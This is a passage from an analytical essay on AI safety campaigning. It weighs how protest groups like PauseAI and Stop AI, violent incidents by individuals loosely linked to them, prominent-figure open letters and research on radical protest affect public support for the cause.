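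On 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", according to Fortune. Wired broke the story without naming him, and Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* noted that it was not yet clear whether he was the activist involved. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quoted a message to staff from a senior member of OpenAI's security team, who wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity". Nobody was hurt at OpenAI. No court has tested the allegations. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

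Stop AI probably handled this about as well as a small volunteer group could. Its members noticed the change in Kirchner because they knew him, and they warned the companies they were campaigning against, which did some damage to their own reputation. A loose network of strangers would have been less likely to notice. But Kirchner was a co-founder who had helped set the group's principles. A code of conduct is of little use when someone that senior stops believing in it, and the press naturally linked him to the group.

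### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later a man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors say he was responsible for both incidents. They also say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of executives at AI companies. According to court filings, he warned in his writings of "impending extinction".

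Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life, and he also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he had acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing, which comes before any trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

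Reporters soon found that he had posted on PauseAI's Discord chat server, and some commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and gave the group's account of his involvement. He had joined the server, which is open to anyone, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in PauseAI and had attended none of its events.

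PauseAI also admitted to a small mistake. It banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, which was routine after a ban. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages. If the moderator had finished, opponents could have accused PauseAI of destroying evidence, and few people would have believed that the deletion was routine. PauseAI made the mistake much less useful to critics by disclosing it itself.

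Stop AI's contact with him was shorter. Several months before the attack, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. The group followed its rules, but lost its only chance to find out why he was asking. Volunteers who run a chat forum can't be expected to assess strangers' mental health. They could agree in advance on whom to alert when someone asks a question like that, although a single question would rarely give police much to act on.

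PauseAI argues that organised movements reduce the danger, because if frightened people have no peaceful way to act, some of them will act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Fortune that the group's work gives people "something other than violence to do". The argument is plausible, but this case does not support it well. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful groups and did not take part in either group's activities. Nobody can count the people who would have turned violent if they hadn't found a group, so the benefit, if it exists, will always be less visible than the failures.

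Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety advocates, draws the opposite conclusion. She told the magazine that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that such talk can radicalise young, anxious followers. She also names Yudkowsky, so her criticism would apply even to a campaign run entirely by famous authors. Lubrano, the researcher on anti-technology extremism, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He also warns that people become more resentful when their worries are dismissed, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines after nobody had listened to them.

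PauseAI called the attack the work of "a lone individual", which may prove correct but went further than the evidence allowed. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. Investigators thought she might have helped him, though the call is weak evidence of that. Campaigners would be safer describing only what they know about their own dealings with a suspect.

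### Did any of this change public opinion?

No published poll seems to have measured opinion of AI safety campaigners before and after these events. The harm that campaigners can describe is mostly lost time and worry. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and landed to find reporters asking her about it. Sizemore said some Stop AI members had become anxious about being linked to it.

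The attack didn't stop PauseAI from recruiting. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled after the Hugging Face break-in three months later. But volunteers are the people least likely to have been put off, and sign-ups might have risen even more without the attack. We have to look at research on other movements for evidence on everybody else.

### How people react to extreme protest

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), with 3,399 participants in all. Different participants read about or saw protests of varying severity, for causes that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. The researchers counted a protest as extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others or highly disruptive. Blocking a highway and vandalising property both qualified.

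People who saw the more extreme protests supported the movement less in all six experiments. In five of the six, they also became less favourable to the cause itself. It made little difference whether they had agreed with the cause beforehand. They saw the extreme protesters as immoral, so they felt they had less in common with the movement. The paper calls this a dilemma because other research suggests that the same tactics attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

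In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Feinberg and Willer joined Brent Simpson to study how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Within each experiment, everyone read about the same moderate group but saw different descriptions of a second group. In some descriptions the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and in some it had a radical agenda.

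Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, but a radical agenda had no such effect. Although the moderate group had not changed, it looked less radical next to people who damaged property, and participants identified with it more. Hopes that a radical flank will help a movement depend on this contrast effect.

These results are compatible because the earlier experiments measured support for the movement that used extreme tactics and for its cause, while the later ones measured support for a different, more moderate group. A blockade could make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI more popular at the same time. Whether the cause gains overall depends on which change is larger and on whether the moderates can use their extra support to achieve anything. Both sets of experiments measured reactions just after people had read or watched something, so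 they can't show how long the effects last.

The best evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its members climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most.

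The rise is small, about one person in 38. There was no control group because nearly the whole country heard about the protests, so something else could have contributed to the rise. Support for climate policies did not measurably change. Most of the authors worked for Social Change Lab, which favours public mobilisation, though the paper passed peer review and Simpson was a co-author. The paper is decent evidence that disruptive protest need not hurt moderates and weaker evidence that it helps them, but it offers little sign that the public moved closer to the policy the protesters wanted.

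Cathy Rogers, another co-author, gave Transformer an example with a clearer result. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 and was very unpopular. Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which milder groups won policy changes. But Rogers said that violence can bring down a whole movement because everyone in it "feels tarnished".

### When protest turns violent

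Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the best-known study of violence and votes, compares US counties near Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 with counties further away. Where the protesters had been non-violent, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Non-violent protests were especially effective when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, because newspapers then wrote about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, newspapers wrote about riots and public order instead.

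Other local conditions could also have caused both the violence and the change in votes, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of the violence. Riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, but fewer people riot in the rain. Rain that month should not have affected how people voted in November in any other way. By comparing wet places with dry ones, Wasow estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide a close election.

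That range is wide, and the method fails if rainy places differed from dry ones in some other way that affected the vote. Violence doesn't always have this result, either. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019) that after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, nearby voters became more willing to spend money on public schools. The riots of 1968 were also much larger than anything connected with AI, so Wasow's figures can't be applied to a single attack on a house. The change of subject probably does carry over. After April 2026, reporters asked Elmore about a firebomb when she wanted to talk about Congress.

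A smaller study may be more relevant because it shows blame spreading from one group to another. In May 2016 police evicted squatters from a former bank in Barcelona, and several nights of street violence followed. Pollsters were already surveying people about 15-M, a broad and mostly peaceful movement against austerity. In *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (2019), Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before the violence with those interviewed after it. Support for 15-M was about 12 percentage points lower afterwards, although 15-M had not organised the riot. The drop was smaller among its core supporters.

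This loss is nearly five times the gain Friends of the Earth made from the motorway protests. The two studies differ in country, tactics and method, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that moderates could lose more from violence near them than they could gain from disruption.

Violence can also keep people away. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mostly non-violent campaigns to remove a government or win independence between 1900 and 2006. On average, campaigns with an armed group alongside them were about as likely to succeed as those without one, but they had lower participation. AI protesters want much less than the fall of a government, but PauseAI's plan depends on attracting many people, and parents with young children will avoid a march if they expect trouble.

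### Can the public tell AI groups apart?

Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates when people can tell the two apart, but doubts that they could in AI safety. The experiments support him that people need to be able to tell them apart. Simpson and his colleagues described both groups to every participant, so nobody could confuse them. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century before Just Stop Oil existed. Someone who knows only that "AI protesters" blocked a door has no moderate group to compare them with, and may think less of anyone who protests about AI.

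PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse. Their names are similar, Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and the Altman suspect had visited both groups' forums. Elmore had to explain that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses. The groups have different goals, a pause and a permanent ban, but this kind of difference had no effect in Simpson's experiments. To distinguish itself, PauseAI would have to rely on people noticing that it obeys the law.

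Some journalists did distinguish between the two groups. Fortune put both in one headline but explained why they had split and what each allowed its members to do. Other coverage mixed different people and events together. Omni's summary of the Wall Street Journal report places Kirchner's disappearance alongside the attack on Altman's home and a shooting in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 shots at a politician's house and left a note opposing data centres. Police had not identified the gunman, so nobody knew whether the shooting had anything to do with fears of superintelligence. The summary also connects the most radical activists with the extinction scenarios of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has never belonged to Stop AI.

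Elmore expects this to improve as the public learns more about AI and it becomes harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush". She may be right in the long run, since few people would now blame Friends of the Earth for a blocked motorway. But environmental groups took decades to become that familiar, and campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait so long.

Donors and officials can learn to tell moderate groups from radical ones sooner than the public can. Herbert Haines (1984) studied the finances of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donations to moderate groups grew as radical groups became more prominent. The donors knew which organisations they preferred and could give to them directly. Similarly, a politician who has met PauseAI's volunteers may find them more reasonable after reading about a blockade. This would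 help PauseAI in private meetings even if most voters could not tell it from Stop AI.

Leicht's worry about shared donors is harder to dismiss, because an opponent needs only one real connection to make groups look like a single operation. Respected people also connect groups. Russell met PauseAI UK before its largest march and let it quote him, and he also testified for Kaufmyn. He had good reasons for both, and neither makes him responsible for a padlocked door. But anyone who wants to argue that scientists, lawful marchers and lawbreakers are one movement can now point to him.

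## Are campaigns led by prominent people easier to control?

People who run prominent-figure campaigns have far more control over their words than movement organisers do, but almost no control over the people who lend their names. Russell had advised on the pause letter of March 2023, but no campaign could have stopped him from testifying for Kaufmyn. A small group has fewer chances to make mistakes than a large one, but millions of people may hear about each mistake.

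Organisers control these campaigns mostly through the text, which a few people write and nobody else can amend. They also choose whom to approach first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter with advice from experts such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Nobody can rewrite a published letter the way Congress could rewrite Forsberg's nuclear freeze. Organisers can also leave most interviews to a few people who know the subject, which is impossible at a march.

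### What five campaigns asked people to sign

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was long for a petition, at nearly 600 words. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies would not. The letter also covered propaganda, lost jobs, watermarks and public funding for safety research.

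Each extra claim gave somebody a reason to object. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose paper on the dangers of language models is the first work in the letter's footnotes, publicly rejected the letter's argument. They thought it dwelt on hypothetical future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing. The institute also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It suggested a limit on the computation used in training, the kind of number Leicht expects to go out of date.

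Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, asked people to sign a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A preamble explained that people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks and that a short text might help, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Sam Altman, who had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", signed the new statement. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) pointed out that it hardly had more nuance.

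The other signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Amodei signed too, but *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement on a web forum, noted that nobody from Meta had. The text contained no policy request, so people who wanted opposite laws could all sign it. The organisers had little trouble controlling the message because it committed nobody to anything specific.

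The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is almost as short but does contain a demand. Signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. But the text doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public support, and Bannon and Rice might disagree widely on both.

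In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits supported them. One was Encode, the youth group Leicht admires.

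In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi explained how the open letter's wording attracted so many senior people. The letter asked only for preparation, so people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down. The drafters also avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

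The post also quotes an estimate, based on signature counts and LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity protects employees, and an anonymous signatory can't embarrass the campaign later, but outsiders can't judge how much that person knows.

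Dario Amodei had no co-signatories when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September (Amodei, 2026), so he could say exactly what he meant, but he alone was responsible for it. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly and set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement.

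| Campaign | Text | Who signed | What the organisers could not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nearly 600 words, asking for a six-month pause | More than 1,100 people at launch, 31,810 in the end | Forged signatures and Musk's new AI company |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words, with no policy ask | Leading scientists and the heads of three AI companies | What those companies did afterwards |
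| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words, asking for a ban with two conditions | More than 134,000 people | How signatories interpret the conditions |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 150 words, asking for tools to slow AI | 1,171 employees at first, nearly 1,400 by autumn | Headlines that reported a call to slow down now |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | A long essay with a three-step plan | Amodei alone | What his supporters meant by "pacing" |

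### Forged signatures

The pause letter had fake signatures before its official release. The Future of Life Institute had told reporters that it verified every signatory by contacting them directly, but Vice's *The open letter to stop dangerous AI race is a huge mess* reported that the early list included people impersonating Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Altman's name was especially confusing because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work on its next model. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Pirate Wires, a technology newsletter, that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that his colleagues removed them as soon as they found out.

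The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and that others then maliciously added names. This explanation is believable, but fake names are likely on a form that anyone can fill in, so staff should have checked famous names before displaying them. The institute stopped showing new signatures until it had verified them.

The lasting damage seems small. In YouGov's polls that week, most Americans supported a pause, though many had probably never heard about the forgeries. The mistake was also easy to fix, since the people whose signatures were forged could say they hadn't signed.

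### What signatories did next

Elon Musk's signature was real and caused a more lasting problem. Fortune (2023) listed him and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak first in its report on the letter. But Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, almost two weeks before the date on the letter, and he launched it that July.

Fortune (2023) reported that his stated aim was to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction. At the launch he said he would pause AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. This position is consistent, since someone can want every company to stop and still prefer to compete if none will. But it made it easy for critics to say that he had wanted a pause to catch up.

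Nobody seems to have measured how much this hurt the letter. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley did not heed the letter, but companies were already ignoring it before Musk launched xAI. The institute could hardly treat him as an ordinary signatory, because he had given it $10 million in 2015.

The extinction statement left its signatories even freer. In May 2023, two weeks before he signed, Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The statement doesn't mention licences, so he broke no promise, and the organisers could not use his signature to hold him to his earlier position.

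On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, some signatories went further than its text in personal comments on the website. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", a demand the drafters had deliberately left out. A month earlier, Anthropic, which supported the statement, had called on the major AI companies to consider a coordinated pause, The Business Times reported.

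Some of the press missed the distinction as well. A CNN report republished as ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that the employees wanted the government to slow AI development. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that they wanted tools to slow it "if it ever becomes necessary", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they had not asked for a stop or a pause. A misleading headline does less harm to a campaign whose text is 150 words long, because anyone can check the headline against the text in a minute.

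The meaning of "pacing" changed quickly once other executives adopted the word. Musk wrote "Dario is right" on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, which also reported that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Musk then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

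Musk's version is close to the opposite of Amodei's plan, which is about how fast companies improve their models and would let evaluators watch the training itself. Under Musk's version, companies could keep building stronger systems in private, which is the outcome that worries Leicht most. A public movement would have had the same trouble with the word, as the October walkout did with "freeze".

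Amodei himself was clearer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. He called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Protesters who had taken his September essay as support for a pause could no longer do so. He was a powerful ally, but he could redefine their cause quickly and without consulting them.

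### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March 2023, as the letter was making news, *Time* magazine published his alternative, an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

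The next day the White House press secretary laughed when a Fox News reporter asked her about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die. The passage on airstrikes drew criticism for longer. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen cited such strikes, and nuclear war, in a widely read essay as examples of how extreme the critics of AI had become. Three years later, after the attack on Altman's home, Weiss-Blatt still counted Yudkowsky among those who radicalise the young.

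Yudkowsky replied that he had described how states would enforce a treaty, and had not invited individuals to commit violence, which he thought would be wrong and achieve nothing. He argued that any ban on a dangerous technology ultimately rests on force, and that it would be dishonest to hide this behind polite phrases. This argument is sound, since states do threaten force over nuclear programmes, and many respectable people have supported it. But he was writing for a general magazine, and many people would see the word "airstrike" in someone else's summary without ever reading about the treaty.

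It is hard to find damage from the article beyond the quotations. It also made Yudkowsky much better known, and Sanders still met him in 2026. The article might have helped the pause letter by making a six-month pause look modest, but Simpson and his colleagues found this kind of benefit only from radical tactics, not from a radical agenda.

If a PauseAI volunteer had written that passage, the group could have disowned the volunteer under its code of conduct. Yudkowsky did not belong to any campaign that could have made him change it. The Future of Life Institute had a carefully checked text of its own, but news coverage that week was still split between that text and his.

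### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried did far more measurable damage. He was the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and time, and many AI safety groups depended on its donors. His charity, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by that September. In November his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The fund's whole staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

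After FTX went bankrupt, some organisations had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruist projects, agreed to return almost $27 million. In autumn 2023, FTX's new managers also asked a court for help getting records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX. The center had become famous a few months earlier for its 22-word statement.

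At his trial Bankman-Fried admitted to serious mistakes in managing risk but denied that he had defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him on all seven counts, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The people who took his money had a better defence, which was that professional investors had also trusted him and that he had lied to everyone. But they had let him become the public face of effective altruism. Surveys by Rethink Priorities found that effective altruists were less satisfied with their community after FTX collapsed. Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so the collapse could do little to change their opinion of it.

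The lost grants hurt the field more than anything Stop AI or PauseAI is known to have done. The loss had nothing to do with messages or tactics. Even a campaign that controls everything it publishes can depend on one person's honesty about money.

### Anthropic and the pledge it dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Campaigners for a pause could cite this as proof that a leading company accepted the principle. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

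Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. *Pacing the Frontier* said much the same about the pressure on each company. If this is right, Anthropic did not contradict itself by dropping its pledge in February and asking the whole industry to slow down in September. But it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. People have less reason to rely on this pledge because Anthropic has already withdrawn one like it.

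Opponents have used the change to attack Anthropic. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, set Amodei's warnings beside the revised commitments and a stock market launch that valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion. Wilcox would probably have attacked the company anyway, and the charge of self-interest predates the change. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of scaring people to get rules that suited the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging from many years of covering business that Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

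An executive can be sincere and still benefit from the rules he proposes. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, said that slowing development helps incumbents when "competition is coming up fast", according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they feared superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* criticized the proposed evaluators. METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, gets some of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. These ties give critics of Amodei's plan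 a concrete objection to the step that was supposed to make his other promises believable, though they don't mean the evaluators will be lenient. The objection would be much weaker if a government appointed and paid the evaluators.

### The scientists who met at Pugwash

The most successful prominent-figure campaign may be the one that scientists began against nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Albert Einstein had agreed to sign it days before he died. Russell chose signatories from both sides of the Cold War so that neither could dismiss the text as propaganda. Two of them, the French communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the American geneticist Hermann Muller, insisted on reservations about the wording, which Russell printed as footnotes.

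The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and in July 1957 twenty-two people met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. They attended as private individuals and kept the discussions confidential, so a Soviet physicist could try out an idea without seeming to commit his government. The meetings became regular, and at one in 1962 American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground explosions. Their governments then discussed the proposal in the talks on a test ban.

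The 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits the scientists' contacts with influencing Soviet policy on testing and, later, on missile defence. But the scientists can't take sole credit for the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both governments and many people were protesting against radioactive fallout. Pugwash and its president, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

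Pugwash did not control its famous names either. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who paid for the first conference, praised the Soviet Union so warmly that it gave him the Lenin Peace Prize. A US Senate subcommittee treated the meetings as a channel for communist influence. Russell turned to civil disobedience and went to prison for a week in 1961, at 89. The conferences survived, probably because their value came from what officials learned from private talks and did not depend on the public's opinion of Russell. Private talks suit work such as verifying an AI treaty, but they would not help campaigners who want voters to pressure a government.

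### Carl Sagan's forecast

Carl Sagan, the American astronomer and television presenter, took the opposite approach. In 1983 he and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents, an effect they called nuclear winter. Sagan described it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers, almost two months before their paper appeared in *Science*.

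Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had encouraged him to seek disarmament. Other scientists thought Sagan had claimed too much too early. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a more detailed climate model in which the cooling was much milder.

In January 1991, Sagan warned that if oil wells burned in the war in Kuwait, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Temperatures fell by several degrees around the Gulf, but little smoke reached the upper atmosphere, and the harvests in Asia did not fail.

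Sagan had described a possibility, and in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) he listed the forecast among his own mistakes. But in 2003, six years after Sagan's death, the novelist Michael Crichton still cited the oil fires in a lecture where he accused climate scientists of letting politics distort their work. The failed forecast was weak evidence against nuclear winter, because burning oil wells differ from burning cities. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found that a large nuclear war could cool the planet severely for years. Critics had used a famous advocate's bad forecast against a theory that it barely tested, and then against scientists in another field.

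AI campaigners are making forecasts that people will be able to check sooner. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Like Sagan's warning, this is about what could happen, and companies' precautions might prevent a takeover. But critics will probably remember the deadline and forget the conditions. Amodei could reduce this risk by saying in advance what evidence, short of a disaster, would show that he was right or wrong.

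### Do experts lose trust when they take sides?

Two experiments tested how an expert's advocacy affects people's trust in that expert. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six versions of a post by a fictional climate scientist, along with his biography. In the mildest version, he reported a scientific finding. In others, he described the dangers of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of possible policies, or urged people to act without naming a policy. In the two strongest, he supported a specific measure, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

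People found the climate scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, and less credible only when he asked for nuclear plants. Taking a position didn't in itself hurt his credibility, since calling for carbon limits didn't lower it. The effect seems to depend on the policy, perhaps because readers expect a climate scientist to want lower emissions but are surprised when he promotes nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the versions.

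This is encouraging for scientists who want to campaign on AI, though people were reacting to a single post by a man they had never heard of and whom nobody was attacking. It also doesn't show whether they would react to a call for an AI pause as they did to the call for carbon limits or as they did to the call for nuclear plants. Researchers could find out cheaply by testing six similar posts attributed to a fictional AI scientist.

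Supporting a candidate is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Floyd Zhang (2023) ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans. Half read about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Donald Trump's supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. When Zhang offered them articles about Covid vaccines, their requests for the ones from *Nature* fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden's supporters hardly changed their opinion of either, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's view of the candidates.

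*Nature* lost readers it wanted to reach, gained almost nothing in return, and reduced trust in scientists who had not endorsed anyone. Some climate advocates make a similar complaint about Al Gore. For AI campaigners, the results suggest that a scientist who asks for a treaty takes a much smaller risk than one who campaigns for a pro-treaty politician.

Neither experiment involved a speaker with money at stake, but an older study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) did look at self-interest. Students read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for increasing or reducing the courts' power. Both speakers were more convincing when they argued against their own interest, and a criminal who wanted more powerful courts could persuade people despite his reputation.

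This may be why so much of the argument over Amodei is about his motives. People who think slowing down would cost Anthropic money have a reason to believe him, while people who think it would protect Anthropic from competitors have a reason not to. Jacob Coxon had a stronger claim to be speaking against his interest, since he gave up his job at Anthropic before warning the public. Wilcox replied in the column by pointing out that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon.

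## Does public campaigning make AI safety a partisan issue?

Donald Trump's supporters trusted *Nature* much less after learning that it had endorsed his opponent. They could similarly turn against AI safety if they came to see it as a Democratic cause. Campaigners on all sides want to avoid this, but they disagree about whether public campaigning makes it more likely.

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues for directing advocacy at a narrow audience. If voters split into camps for and against safety, advocates would find it harder to work with the party that rejected their cause. The party that adopted it would fit AI policy into its existing ideology and might ignore dangers that didn't fit. A movement could try to stay neutral, but the writer doubts that its members would keep quiet about their other convictions, especially those they also thought vital to humanity's future.

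Elmore expects AI to become a partisan issue with or without a movement. Still, when she argued for public advocacy in 2023, she named partisanship as its biggest danger. In her nightmare scenario, Trump says he wants to "Pause AI", and overnight the phrase becomes a sign of loyalty to him. His opponents begin to sympathise with the companies that want to go faster, and people associate anyone who proposes regulation with Trump. Elmore didn't think campaigners could do much to prevent this, but she recommended a broad coalition, because opponents find it harder to tie a cause to one party when its supporters are politically varied.

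In this nightmare the movement does nothing wrong. A politician ruins its slogan by agreeing with it.

### Two explanations for a partisan split

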